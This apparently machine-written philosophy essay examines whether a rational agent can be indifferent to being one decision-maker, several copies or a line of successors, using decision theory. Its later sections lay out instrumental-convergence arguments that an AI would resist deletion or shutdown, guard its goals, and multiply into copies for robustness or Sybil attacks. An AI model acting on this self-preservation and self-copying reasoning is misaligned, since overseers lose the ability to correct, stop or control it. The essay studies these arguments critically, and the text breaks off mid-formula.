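# Can a rational agent be indifferent to its own organisational form?

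## What it means to prefer or be indifferent to an organisational form

An agent's organisational form covers whether it is one decision-maker or several, whether it has copies, and whether it is long-lived or eventually replaced by successors. Suppose an agent wants to turn a burnt valley back into forest. It can do the whole job as one decision-maker, or it can make two copies of itself so that three decision-makers with the same goal each look after a third of the valley. If the same trees end up in the same places either way, it is unclear whether the agent has any reason to prefer one form to the other.

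People face only limited versions of the choice between organisational forms, such as when a founder hands a charity to trustees or a farmer leaves the land to three children, but software can face the full choice. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on liability for the actions of AI agents, says that AIs can "copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will." It is disputed whether rationality lets an agent be indifferent between such forms, and whether an agent that prefers to stay single must be willing to give that up for some finite gain in other things it values. Both questions concern preference, so this section starts with decision theory.

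### Preference, indifference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. To prefer one option to another is to consider it more desirable or more worthy of choice. The encyclopedia's *Preferences* (2006) allows both individuals and collectives to have preferences, so three copies of an agent could have a preference as a group. An agent is indifferent between two options when it considers each at least as good as the other. The standard theory's two basic conditions on preferences are completeness, which means that the agent can compare any two options, and transitivity, which means that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

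Utility is a number that represents such a ranking. Decision theorists use lotteries to measure how much better one option is than another. Suppose they assign a utility of 0 to a bare valley and 1 to a full forest. A half-restored forest then has a utility of 0.75 if the agent is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the full forest and a 1/4 chance of the bare valley. The expected utility of an uncertain option is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by that result's probability. The orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

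In an invented example, an agent values a full forest at 1, a half-restored one at 0.75 and a bare valley at 0. As a single decision-maker, it has an 80% chance of a full forest and a 20% chance of a bare valley, which gives an expected value of 0.8. As three copies, it has a 50% chance of a full forest, a 40% chance of a half-restored one (one copy may fail where the others succeed) and a 10% chance of a bare valley. That gives 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75, which is also 0.8, so the agent is indifferent between the two forms. If one percentage point moved from a bare valley to a full forest in the second case, the expected value would rise to 0.81 and the agent would prefer to be three copies. Indifference requires an exact tie, so even a small change to just one of the expected values ends it.

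Unlike indifference, a preferential gap can persist when one option is slightly improved. The *Preferences* entry gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Sparing one small pyramid would probably not settle the choice for her, though it would if she were indifferent. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, so an agent with a gap between being one and being three would not be irrational for that reason alone. But some gaps exist only because the agent hasn't reflected, and an agent that has never thought about becoming three may turn out to have a firm view once it does. The absence of a preference is therefore weak evidence of indifference.

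### Valuing a form and using one

In the forest sums, form matters only through its effect on the trees, so it has instrumental value, meaning that it is valuable because it helps achieve something else. Final value is the value something has to an agent for its own sake. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against conflating this distinction with the one between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. According to *A Distinction in Value* (1999), a thing's value is intrinsic if it depends on the thing's internal properties, and final if the thing is valuable as an end. Philosophers traditionally took intrinsic and final value to coincide, but Korsgaard and others hold that some final values are not intrinsic.

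If someone starts a copy of the forest agent in another building, nothing inside the original changes, including its memories and plans, but it is no longer the only one. So if being the only one has final value for it, that value does not rest on internal properties. On Korsgaard's side of the dispute, an agent can value a relation to the rest of the world for its own sake, so the preference is not confused just because copying leaves the original as it was.

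An object-level goal is a goal about the world that does not mention how the agent pursuing it is organised, such as "that the valley be forest". A structural preference is a preference for one form over another when the object-level result is the same. We can test whether an agent has one by keeping the forest, its date, its cost and the odds of getting it the same and varying only the form. Some goals do not fit neatly into either category. Arbel and colleagues call a goal indexical if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. Their example is climbing Kilimanjaro, since a friend's ascent does not satisfy my wish to climb it. Similarly, an agent whose goal is "that I restore the valley" has a stake in who does the planting, even if it has never thought about its own form.

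### How form can vary

The number of copies is the most obvious dimension, but it is less simple than it looks. Arbel and colleagues point out that whoever copies an AI agent has to decide how much to copy: the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), the weights with their standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far as well. A copy of the weights alone would have the forest agent's general abilities but know nothing about the valley.

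An agent can also divide its functions. The forum post *Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024) lists four features that an agent normally has. Someone making tea, for example, wants a cup of tea (a goal), knows where the kettle is (awareness of the situation), works out that they should go downstairs and put it on (planning), and has the hands and legs to do it (the capacity to act). A human being has all four, but familiar arrangements already spread them over more than one party.

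| Arrangement | Has the goal | Knows the situation | Plans | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person making tea | The person | The person | The person | The person |
| A client with a coach | Client | Client | Coach | Client |
| A firm with a management consultant | Firm | Consultant | Consultant | Firm |
| An employer with a web designer | Employer | Employer broadly, designer in detail | Designer, within the brief | Designer |
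| A patient in a coma with a doctor | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |

The forest agent could likewise keep the goal and get its planning from another system. This would split its functions without creating a second agent, because the post allows for systems that supply useful plans but have no goals of their own. The post treats whether engineers can build a strong general planner with no aims of its own as an open practical problem. About a year later, one of its writers judged that *Decomposing Agency* raises many more questions than it answers. Its list of four functions may not be the best one, but it shows that an agent can be unified in one function and split in another, so the question of whether it is one agent or many may have no single answer.

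Succession is a change of form over time. Sixty years is a long time for software, and the agent that sees the last trees planted may share nothing with the one that began. The handover can be abrupt, with one agent ending and another taking over the goal, or gradual. Arbel and colleagues compare the gradual kind to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one. In their example, an AI agent receives new weights, then changed instructions, then new context, with no obvious moment at which the first agent stops and another starts.

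Agents can also merge. Three copies may pool what they know and become one again, or the forest agent may join a larger whole, such as a regional body that also looks after other valleys. Corporations are the best-known example of such a whole. The law treats a corporation as one actor even after every shareholder, manager and employee has changed.

### Three questions about form

It is easy to run together three questions, and an argument that settles one of them often looks as if it settled the others.

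1. Can a rational agent be indifferent to its form for its own sake, with the object-level result held fixed?
2. Can it still be indifferent once it counts the consequences of each form?
3. If it prefers to stay single, does that preference have a finite price?

Ordinary decision theory allows an agent to care about its organisational form for its own sake or to be indifferent to it. The theory gives what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a minimal account of rationality, and it leaves aside which desires are appropriate. An agent can satisfy completeness and transitivity whether it ranks "one decision-maker, full forest" level with "three copies, full forest" or prefers one of the two. Anyone who thinks that a rational agent must value its own unity therefore needs a richer account of rationality, or a claim about what something must be like to be an agent at all.

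Once we count consequences, an agent that cares only about the forest will nearly always prefer some form to another. Forms differ in speed, cost and risk, and an exact tie, such as 0.8 against 0.8, would be a coincidence. Confusion usually starts when people don't separate this instrumental preference from a structural one. An agent whose goal does not mention its form has no structural preference, but it may still care whether it is split. And if splitting is safer, the agent has an instrumental reason to split, though we can't infer from this what it values for its own sake.

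A preference for staying single can be bounded or unbounded. Suppose that the agent values staying single, and that this adds 0.05 to the utility of any result it reaches as one decision-maker. It now rates staying single at 0.85, so it will refuse to become three copies with an expected utility of 0.81 but will agree if their expected utility is 0.9. This preference is bounded, because the agent would give up at most five percentage points of the chance of a full forest to stay single. (Utilities measure options only against one another, so the strength of the preference has to be stated in terms of something else the agent wants.) If the preference were unbounded, no improvement in the forest's chances could outweigh it. Whether the standard axioms allow such a preference is a question for formal decision theory. Both kinds are structural preferences, so showing that a rational agent may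 have a structural preference does not show that it may have an unbounded one.

### The case for splitting, and what counts as one agent

A very short post on the discussion forum LessWrong argues that advanced AI will multiply into a closely coordinated population, rather than remain the single system, growing and acquiring resources, that others picture. Several smaller agents may handle several tasks with fewer resources than one large agent. By copying itself, an AI gains capability without having to work out how to give a new kind of agent the right goals. A population is harder to wipe out than an individual, and it can try different strategies. Copies might also mount a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to gain influence. Over long distances, especially in space, signals travel too slowly for one centre to make quick decisions everywhere. The post concludes that making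 copies is a convergent instrumental subgoal, a step that helps with almost any final goal.

All of these reasons are instrumental. If they are all sound, an agent that cares only about its forest has grounds to split, but they don't settle whether it might also value staying single. Some are also stronger than others. The point about cost has some support from Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, which considers five independent subtasks. A language model that does them in sequence still carries its stored working from the first four when it reaches the fifth, which is wasteful compared with doing all five in parallel. But Epoch AI also notes that multi-agent systems do better by making use of more computation than a single model would, and that price-conscious customers may prefer the cheaper, worse result. So splitting can save computation on a fixed set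 of independent tasks but still increase total spending.

One commenter found the post hard to evaluate because it did not explain what separates a single agent from multiple agents. The commenter imagined a human brain cut in half, with the halves kept in separate tanks and joined by a slow link that loses detail, and asked whether this would be one agent or two. Each half keeps some function on its own, so one might even ask whether an ordinary person is already two agents.

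The same critic used the missing definition against the post's particular claims. A program spread over millions of computers keeps running, only slower, when half of them fail, so one agent can have the safety that the post credits to a population. A single AI could open a million fake accounts. One computer on Earth and another on Mars could each take small decisions on the spot while sharing their long-term plans in raw form, and the critic's answer to whether that makes them two agents was "Kind of." Division also has disadvantages. Solving ten copies of a problem together can take less than ten times the work of solving one. And if each worker in a hotel has noticed one slightly odd thing, it takes a detective who interviews them all to see the crime. Another commenter asked whether a nation-state is a single agent, and if not, why not. These objections show that several of the supposed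 benefits of splitting come from distributing hardware, which an agent can do without becoming many in any other sense, but they do not show that splitting is a bad idea.

To count agents, Arbel and colleagues define an agent as an entity, or collection of entities, that acts to bring about a relatively coherent set of goals. Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is content so long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and the law has to treat the pair as one agent.

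From here on, "agent" has this meaning, and "decision-maker" means a part of an agent that takes in information and chooses actions without waiting for the other parts. One agent can therefore contain several decision-makers. The brain halves are one agent if they work for the same goals, but they are two decision-makers for any choice they must make faster than the link between them can carry signals. The computers on Earth and Mars are also one agent, with two decision-makers for daily choices and arguably one for choices made over a century. "Staying a single entity" then means staying one decision-maker.

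Counting agents by their goals is practical but imperfect. Coherence comes in degrees, and Arbel and colleagues concede that two AI instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Other writers use different criteria, such as a physical or statistical boundary. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) looks for the subject of a language model's apparent beliefs and desires, and finds a strong candidate in the "virtual instance", the model as it takes part in a single conversation. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes the identity of a self from the number of its realisations, so two systems can have the same functional self and still be two candidates for moral concern. Both works are about minds and welfare, where there may be good reason to count two systems separately even if they have the same goals, but goals are the more useful criterion when the question is what an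 agent would choose.

By this count, the three forest copies are one agent with three decision-makers if each wants the valley forested no matter who does it. If the original had wanted to restore the valley itself, the copies would be three agents from the moment they started running, and each tree one copy planted would be a missed opportunity for the other two.

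## How much staying a single entity can be worth

To measure how much an agent values staying a single entity, we can write each outcome as a pair (x, s), where x is the object-level result, such as a half-restored valley, and s is the form in which the agent reaches it, "single" or "split". The agent assigns utility to the pair. U(full forest, single) is the utility of a full forest that one decision-maker planted, and U(full forest, split) is the utility of an identical forest that three copies planted.

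An agent is indifferent to form for its own sake if U(x, s) = U(x, s′) for every result x and any two forms s and s′. The equality must hold for failures as well as successes. An agent might not mind which form produced a full forest but, if the valley stays bare, prefer to have failed as one decision-maker. That agent has a structural preference, even though it applies only when the agent fails.

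Expected utility theory allows an agent to be indifferent to its own organisational form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms if and only if some function gives each outcome a real number and the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The first two axioms are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, requires that mixing two options with the same chance of some third thing does not change which of them the agent prefers. The fourth, continuity, determines whether staying a single entity can have infinite value.

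The theorem's converse also holds, so any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies all four axioms. One suitable utility function is therefore enough to show that indifference to form is consistent with them. Let u be any utility function for forests, and let U(x, s) = u(x). U doesn't depend on the agent's form, s, any more than it depends on the colour of the seed trays. The indifference extends to gambles, because two plans with the same odds of each forest have the same expected utility, whatever they do to the agent's form.

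### A bonus for staying single

The simplest way to let form matter is U(x, s) = u(x) + b(s), where b(s) is a bonus k if the agent is single and zero if it is split. This keeps the arithmetic easy but assumes that being single is worth the same whatever happens to the valley, which need not be true of every agent. Here u runs from 0 for a bare valley to 100 for a full forest, so the earlier bonus of 0.05 becomes k = 5.

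Suppose the agent expects a u of 60 if it stays single and 75 if it splits. Staying single adds k to its total, so the agent splits exactly when the expected gain in u, here 15, is greater than k. If k is 10, staying single is worth only 70, so the agent splits.

At k = 150, the agent will never choose a certain split, because the largest possible gain in u is 100. It prefers even a bare valley as one decision-maker (150) to a full forest as three (100). It will still accept a small risk of splitting for a large enough gain in expected u, though its choices between certain outcomes would not reveal this. Suppose a new plan raises the expected u from 60 to 62 and carries a 1% risk that the agent ends up split. The risk lowers the expected value by 1% of 150, or 1.5, which is less than the gain of 2, so the agent accepts the plan.

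More generally, the agent accepts a probability p of a split for a gain g whenever g > pk. For a gain of 2, the agent with k = 150 will take any risk below about 1.3%. If k were a thousand times larger, the limit would fall to about 13 in a million, which is still above zero. So if an agent refuses a certain split whatever the gain offered, that is not evidence that its preference is unbounded. Testing whether the preference is bounded requires offering the agent small risks of a split.

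### Why continuity makes the price finite

The philosopher Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* states the continuity axiom, which is that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Let A be "single, with a forest worth 62", B "single, with a forest worth 60" and C "split, with a forest worth 60". For the agent with k = 150, these have utilities of 212, 210 and 60. It is indifferent when p is 150/152, where the risk of a split is about 1.3%. Continuity rules out an agent that places infinite value on staying single, because such an agent would turn the gamble down at every p below 1.

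The axiom follows if utilities are real numbers and the agent ranks gambles by expected utility, because any number between two others is a weighted average of them, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*. The agent is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble between A and C when the risk of C equals (U(A) − U(B)) / (U(A) − U(C)). The numerator is positive because the agent prefers A to B, and the denominator is finite, so this risk may be minute but is never zero.

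Whether a rational agent must place only finite value on its unity therefore depends on whether rationality requires continuity, and many people doubt that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of accepting some probability of death for a gain of $10. Many people think they would accept none, yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, at some tiny risk of a fatal accident. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this familiar reply misses the point, because it shows that people take such risks, not that refusing them would be unreasonable. Stefánsson adds that the person stepping into the road may not even think of the possibility of death.

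### Preferences that refuse every risk

A preference with an infinite price is called lexical, because the agent compares options as a dictionary orders words: the first letter decides, and later letters count only when earlier ones are the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered utilities of this kind in 1947, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), and the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out the theory in 1954. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, restate his result. If an agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, it still maximises expected utility, but its utilities are lists of numbers that it compares entry by entry. (They state the theorem for finite lists. Nakamura notes that Hausner's own axioms give infinite ones.)

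The forest agent needs only two entries, the probability of staying single and the expected u. Suppose one plan keeps the agent single for certain with an expected u of 5, while another has an expected u of 100 and a one-in-a-billion risk of a split. The lexical agent takes the first plan. The agent with k = 150 takes the second, because the risk subtracts only 0.00000015 points and the gain is 95. The two agents would agree on every choice between certain outcomes.

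An agent that gives up continuity can still plan. For finite decision problems in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexical agent always has a fixed, non-random policy that is best from every starting point. They contrast this with a cap on risk, such as "never accept more than a 1% chance of a split, and otherwise get as much forest as possible". The cap breaks independence as well as continuity, although it looks more moderate. The best policy under it may involve randomising and may depend on where the agent starts.

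An agent with a lexical preference may rarely be able to act on its lower-ranked preferences when outcomes are uncertain. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider the case in which the more important dimension has only two values, 1 and 0, as with single and split. Under uncertainty, the expected value on that dimension can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a difference in its ninth decimal place outranks any amount of forest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for an absolute ban on killing innocent people, because a great many acts carry some small chance of killing one. Nearly everything the forest agent does, from storing a backup to hiring a contractor, would slightly change the probability of a split. Its wish for a forest would then affect its choice only between plans with exactly the same probability of a split, and it would rarely have two such plans.

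Repetition makes this worse. Suppose the agent turns down 500 improvements, each worth 0.1 points and each with a one-in-a-billion risk of a split. It has given up 50 points, half the value of a full forest, to avoid a total risk of about one in two million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply, on behalf of the person who refuses, that a single decision can be reasonable even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy. That may help a person who faces one such choice in a lifetime, but it helps much less if the agent knows it faces them daily.

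Another argument against lexical preferences uses a series of small steps. It goes back to the philosopher Larry Temkin, whose example is a well-paid person who loses one dollar of yearly income at a time until nothing is left. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz showed that his proof fails and gave a better one. The argument applies here only if there are small steps between being single and being split. Unity does seem to come in degrees, because the links between an agent's parts can be faster or slower.

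Suppose an agent could take five forms, a to e. In a, its parts share everything at once. The link between them gets steadily slower through b, c and d, and in e there is no link. The agent likes each form a little less than the one before, but suppose it accepts small trade-offs between neighbours. It is indifferent between b and a gamble on a or c, between c and a gamble on b or d, and between d and a gamble on c or e. We can replace d in the second gamble with the equally good gamble on c or e, and then replace c in the first gamble with the result. The agent is therefore indifferent between b and a compound gamble whose best prize is a and which includes some chance of e. If the worse prize has a 1% chance at each step, the chance of e is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. So the agent accepts a risk of complete separation for, at best, a slightly faster link.

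This proof assumes independence, meaning that swapping a prize for an equally good one never changes the value of a gamble. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that assumption is controversial, but they object more to the idea that an agent will accept trade-offs at every small step, which resembles the puzzle of when a shrinking heap of sand stops being a heap. Stefánsson reaches much the same result without independence, from assumptions about how the agent trades probabilities against outcomes. He also shows that an agent can avoid the result by accepting trade-offs among tolerable outcomes and stopping once they reach catastrophic ones. That is consistent, but the forest agent would have to pick a link speed at which it stops being one decision-maker and treat anything slightly slower as a catastrophe.

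Stefánsson also describes a middle position, which may be closer to what people mean when they call something priceless. His example ranks ten outcomes, of which only the worst is catastrophic. The agent will accept some risk of the worst outcome to move up seven places or more, but none to move up one. A forest agent like this would never risk a split for two extra points of forest, though it might for the difference between a nearly bare valley and a full forest. But it would have to give up independence. Under independence, an agent that accepts some risk of a split for a large gain, and makes ordinary trade-offs between forests, must also accept a smaller risk for a small gain. Stefánsson accepts this because he rejects independence for other reasons.

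The dispute over lexical utilities continues, mostly in work on climate policy and the precautionary principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Bartha, C. Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel defend them, Stefánsson objected in 2024 that they make an agent hypersensitive to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees, and the three replied in 2025. Shakerinava and colleagues see uses for lexical goals in AI safety but accept that such goals suit only cases in which no trade-off is possible, and that these may be uncommon. An agent can therefore place infinite value on staying a single entity without contradicting itself, and only someone who takes continuity to be a requirement of rationality can call this irrational outright. But it is very hard to combine such a value with another goal that affects what the agent does.

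### What staying single is worth as a means

If k is zero, the agent cares only about the forest, and staying as it is can still be worth something, but only as a means. Suppose the agent expects to achieve V if it carries on, and a replacement would achieve a fraction q of that. Replacing the agent would then lose (1 − q)V, which is the most it should give up to stay in place.

For V = 80 and q = 0.9, the replacement would achieve 72, so keeping the original is worth 8. If q = 1, keeping the original is worth nothing. If q = 1.1, the replacement would achieve 88 and keeping the original is worth −8, which means that the agent should be willing to give up as much as 8 points of forest to have the replacement take over. (Utility has no natural zero, so the fraction q depends on setting zero at a bare valley. The difference in points does not.)

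The fraction q must account for everything that can go wrong with the handover. If a replacement is as good as the original but takes over only nine times in ten, and the valley is bare otherwise, q is also 0.9. Protecting the original is worth even less if the threat to it is uncertain. If there is a 10% chance that something will destroy it, complete protection is worth 10% of 8, or 0.8 points.

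Even when (1 − q)V is positive, the agent may have no good reason to defend itself. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take. Likewise, an agent whose survival is worth 8 points to the forest should not give up 10 points of forest to secure it.

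The same formula covers splitting. In the earlier example, the single agent expected 60 and the three copies 75, so q is 1.25 and staying single has an instrumental value of (1 − 1.25) × 60, or −15. If the agent also has a bonus k for unity, the full value of staying single is k + (1 − q)V. Here k is the final value of unity, and (1 − q)V is its instrumental value, which is the only part that changes if the copies are better. At k = 10 the total is −5, so the agent splits.

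### Telling indifference from a gap

An agent that expresses no preference between the two forms may have a k of zero, or it may be unable to compare them. The small-improvement test distinguishes these cases. We offer the agent the same forest in either form, then add one point of forest to one option, and then to the other instead.

| Agent | Same forest either way | One extra point if single | One extra point if split |
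|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (k = 0) | Tie | Prefers single | Prefers split |
| Bonus of 10 for being single | Prefers single | Prefers single | Prefers single |
| Preferential gap | No preference | No preference | No preference |

The test needs to add the extra point to each form in turn. If only the single form ever received it, an indifferent agent would make the same choices as one with a tiny, undisclosed bonus for staying single. The size of the improvement also matters, because a large enough one will usually outweigh an existing preference.

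One way to model a gap is to let k be imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a popular approach that represents an agent's unsettled desires with a set of utility functions. Suppose the forest agent's desires fit any k from −5 to 10. It prefers to split if splitting would raise u by more than 10, because splitting then has higher utility on every function in the set. It prefers to stay single if splitting would lower u by more than 5, and in between it has no preference. If splitting offers a gain of 4 and someone raises this to 5, the agent still has no preference. In the original example, where the gain is 15, the agent splits without having settled how much staying single is worth.

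The difference between a tie and a gap also shows up in trades. Mandler (2025) proposes a test in which two options are indifferent if swapping one for the other can never turn a harmless series of trades into a harmful one. Suppose an agent with a gap is a single entity and has a forest worth 61. It has no preference between this and being split with a forest worth 60, so it may agree to swap. It also has no preference between being split with that forest and being single with a forest worth 60, so it may swap again. It is then a single entity again, but its forest is worth one point less and it has gained nothing in return. An indifferent agent would refuse the first swap, because it prefers the forest worth 61 whether it is single or split. An agent with a gap can avoid the loss by remembering what it gave up and refusing the second swap.

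### Why ties are rare and indifference need not be

Mandler also notes that classical economic theory treats indifference as rare. This is right for ties in expected value between two particular plans. The two plans in the first forest example tied only because a half-restored forest was worth exactly 75 points out of 100. The agent would split at 76 and stay single at 74. Gallow proves more generally that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. The desires that rank them exactly equal form a thin boundary between those two groups, so an agent will seldom be indifferent between the acts unless someone arranges it, for instance with a payment that exactly makes up the difference.

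Indifference to form for its own sake holds because s does not appear in the goal, not because two quantities happen to cancel out, so it survives any change in the odds, the costs or the worth of a half-restored forest. However, k = 0 is still a single point on a line of possible values, and how common it is depends on how agents come to have their goals, which the axioms don't specify. If an agent's desires came from giving every possible world a random number, as in Gallow's model, "full forest, single" and "full forest, split" would almost never get the same number, so indifference to form would be a coincidence. But a goal such as "that the valley be forest" depends on only a few features of the world, and an agent with such a goal is indifferent to many other things, including its own form.

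An agent with k = 0 is also the easiest to move from one form to another. It will split to gain a tenth of a point of forest, and merge again as soon as the advantage reverses.

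## Whether almost any goal gives a reason to survive

An agent that places no final value on its organisational form may place none on its own existence either. According to a well-known argument, it will try to survive anyway, because almost any goal gives it a reason to. That is also a reason to refuse to split if the agent must go on existing as one decision-maker, but not if it only needs someone to go on pursuing the goal.

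### From a goal to a reason to exist

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He uses "drives" for tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and he counts self-protection among them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on that paper, he gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, which is a very bad result by the standard of its goal, so it will act to prevent being turned off even though nobody gave it a wish to live.

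The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the argument more general. We can set out his reasoning in four steps.

1. The agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. In many possible futures the agent, if it still exists, can do things that make the goal more likely to be achieved.
3. So the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent still exists.
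4. So the agent has an instrumental reason to try to go on existing.

The forest agent is ten years into a sixty-year project and still has most of its trees to plant. If someone deletes it now, those trees may never be planted. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid deletion, even if it doesn't value its own existence for its own sake. Bostrom thinks that people seem to place some value on survival for its own sake, but that designers could build an artificial agent that places none. Under a fairly wide range of conditions, such an agent would still care to some degree about surviving as a means to its goals.

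The first step has exceptions. In Gallow's example, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so it has no reason to survive after the delivery. An agent whose goal is to turn itself off is another exception, though Omohundro calls goals like this "perverse" and thinks they are irrelevant to most real systems.

The third step does not follow from the second. Even if the agent could help, the goal might not suffer without it, because someone else might do the same work. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* supplies the missing premise in its summary of Omohundro, which says that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. This is plausible for a lone chess robot, since nobody else cares how much chess it plays. It is much less plausible for an agent that can run in two places at once, since one instance could do the other's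 work.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin finds a similar gap in the argument that almost any goal gives a very capable agent a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals. Wanting to stay dry, for example, gives me no reason to put up an umbrella that is full of holes. Sharadin argues that we therefore need an account of what promoting a goal is, and that both kinds he examines, one based on probability and one on fit, undermine the conclusion about resources. For survival, a natural test is the earlier comparison between the agent and a replacement. By that test, the agent's survival promotes nothing if the replacement is equally good (q = 1).

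### What has to survive

Bostrom argues separately that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, since it is more likely to promote its present goals in the future if it still has them then. He calls this goal-content integrity and considers it "in a sense even more fundamental than survival". Survival may seem more fundamental to people, he thinks, because it is usually among our final goals. A software agent can easily move to another body or make an exact duplicate of itself, so preserving one particular program or machine need not matter much to it.

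Advanced software agents might also swap memories, download skills and rebuild their own personalities. Bostrom suggests that a population of them could resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of distinct, lasting persons. For some purposes, it might be better to divide such a population into "teleological threads", each made up of the processes that serve the same final values, regardless of their bodies, personalities, memories or abilities.

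Suppose that the forest agent moves from one computer to another, takes over a second system's records of past droughts, acquires a new personality and finally becomes three copies. A single teleological thread runs through all these changes because the goal stays the same, even though someone counting computers or sets of memories would count several agents. The thread would break if someone changed the goal to building a golf course, even if the computer, memories and personality stayed the same. On this view, Bostrom says, goal continuity is a key part of survival.

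This is close to counting agents by their goals, as Arbel and colleagues do, and it explains why the argument for survival has so little to do with form. But goal continuity alone is not enough. A file that says "make the valley a forest", on a disk that nobody ever runs, preserves the goal and plants no trees. The reasoning behind Bostrom's four steps requires that the goal persist in something able to act on it. (He also lists situations in which an agent might change its own goal, for instance so that others will trust its promises. Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal is a separate question.)

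Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, agrees that the utility function is the "most precious part" of a system and that losing one copy matters less when there are many. But he expects that copied systems will usually still protect themselves, because each will be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. This is the best reason I know of for an agent to favour itself over a copy when its goal doesn't mention either of them. The reason is still instrumental, and it is only as strong as the agent's doubt about the copy. If the agent could check that the copy had the same goal and abilities, the reason would disappear. It is also a reason to keep the original running, which the agent can do while having any number of copies.

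### When the weaker agent should give way

LessWrong Wiki describes a case in which an AI's goals can give it a reason not to survive. If two AIs have the same goals, the less capable one may conclude that it should destroy itself so that the stronger one can control the universe.

A weaker agent has a reason to shut down only if it uses up something that a stronger agent with the same goal would use better. Suppose that two agents want the valley forested and have only one computer between them. The stronger would produce a forest worth 80 if it had the computer to itself, and the weaker would produce one worth 70. If they shared the computer, both would run slowly and they would produce one worth 76. The weaker agent should shut down, because sharing the computer would lower the forest's value by 4. But if there were a second computer, and together they could produce a forest worth 85,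 the weaker agent should keep running.

The weaker agent also has to trust that the stronger one shares its goal. Suppose the weaker agent controls which of them gets the computer, and the valley stays bare if the stronger one gets it but doesn't want a forest. If r is the probability that the stronger agent wants a forest, stepping aside is worth 80r and carrying on is worth 70, so the weaker agent should step aside when r is above 0.875. If the two agents are equally able, any doubt about the other's goal gives the deciding agent a reason to carry on, which is Omohundro's point about copies.

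This case may be quite ordinary, although the wiki lists it among "pathological cases". Omohundro also expects advanced systems to improve themselves, and ultimately to redesign themselves completely. An agent that writes a better version of itself and hands over its computer behaves just like the weaker twin. So self-preservation conflicts with self-improvement if it means keeping the present program running, but not if it means ensuring that the agent's goal is still pursued.

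An agent with the indexical goal "that I restore the valley" would refuse to step aside, however good the other agent was.

### Goals drawn at random

"Almost any goal" is a claim about proportions, so examples such as chess and forests can't establish it. Gallow tests it by asking what we should expect an agent to do if we knew nothing about its desires. He gives each possible world a random number, which is higher the more the agent likes that world, and makes three assumptions about these numbers. They all have the same expected value. Each is as likely to exceed that value by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Knowing some of the numbers doesn't help us predict the others.

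The results depend partly on how much detail a world includes. If a world includes only the state of the valley, the agent might reach the same world, one with a full forest, whether it shuts down or carries on. Gallow calls a decision "small world" when two acts might lead to the same world. In a "grand world" decision, the worlds also include what the agent did, so no two acts can lead to the same world, and the agent may care which act it performed.

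Gallow illustrates this with an agent that has one act for each world, which is certain to bring that world about, and one further act that might bring about any of them. In the small-world version, the uncertain act is never better than all the others, whatever the agent desires, because one of the certain acts leads to its favourite world. In the grand-world version, the agent might prefer not to know what is coming, and then the uncertain act can be best. Gallow thinks real agents face grand-world decisions.

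His central result, Proposition 3, concerns a single decision with no later choices. In such a decision, randomly drawn desires are exactly as likely to favour act A over act B as B over A. This is because each agent that prefers A has a counterpart that prefers B and was just as likely to be drawn. The counterpart's desires are the original's reflected around the average, so it dislikes a world by as much as the original likes it. If A is resisting deletion and B is accepting it, a randomly drawn agent is therefore as likely to prefer accepting deletion as resisting it.

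When there are three or more acts, even odds between each pair do not make every act equally likely to be chosen. Gallow now assumes that the numbers for all worlds come from the same bell curve. He measures how little an act A leaves to chance by

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²),

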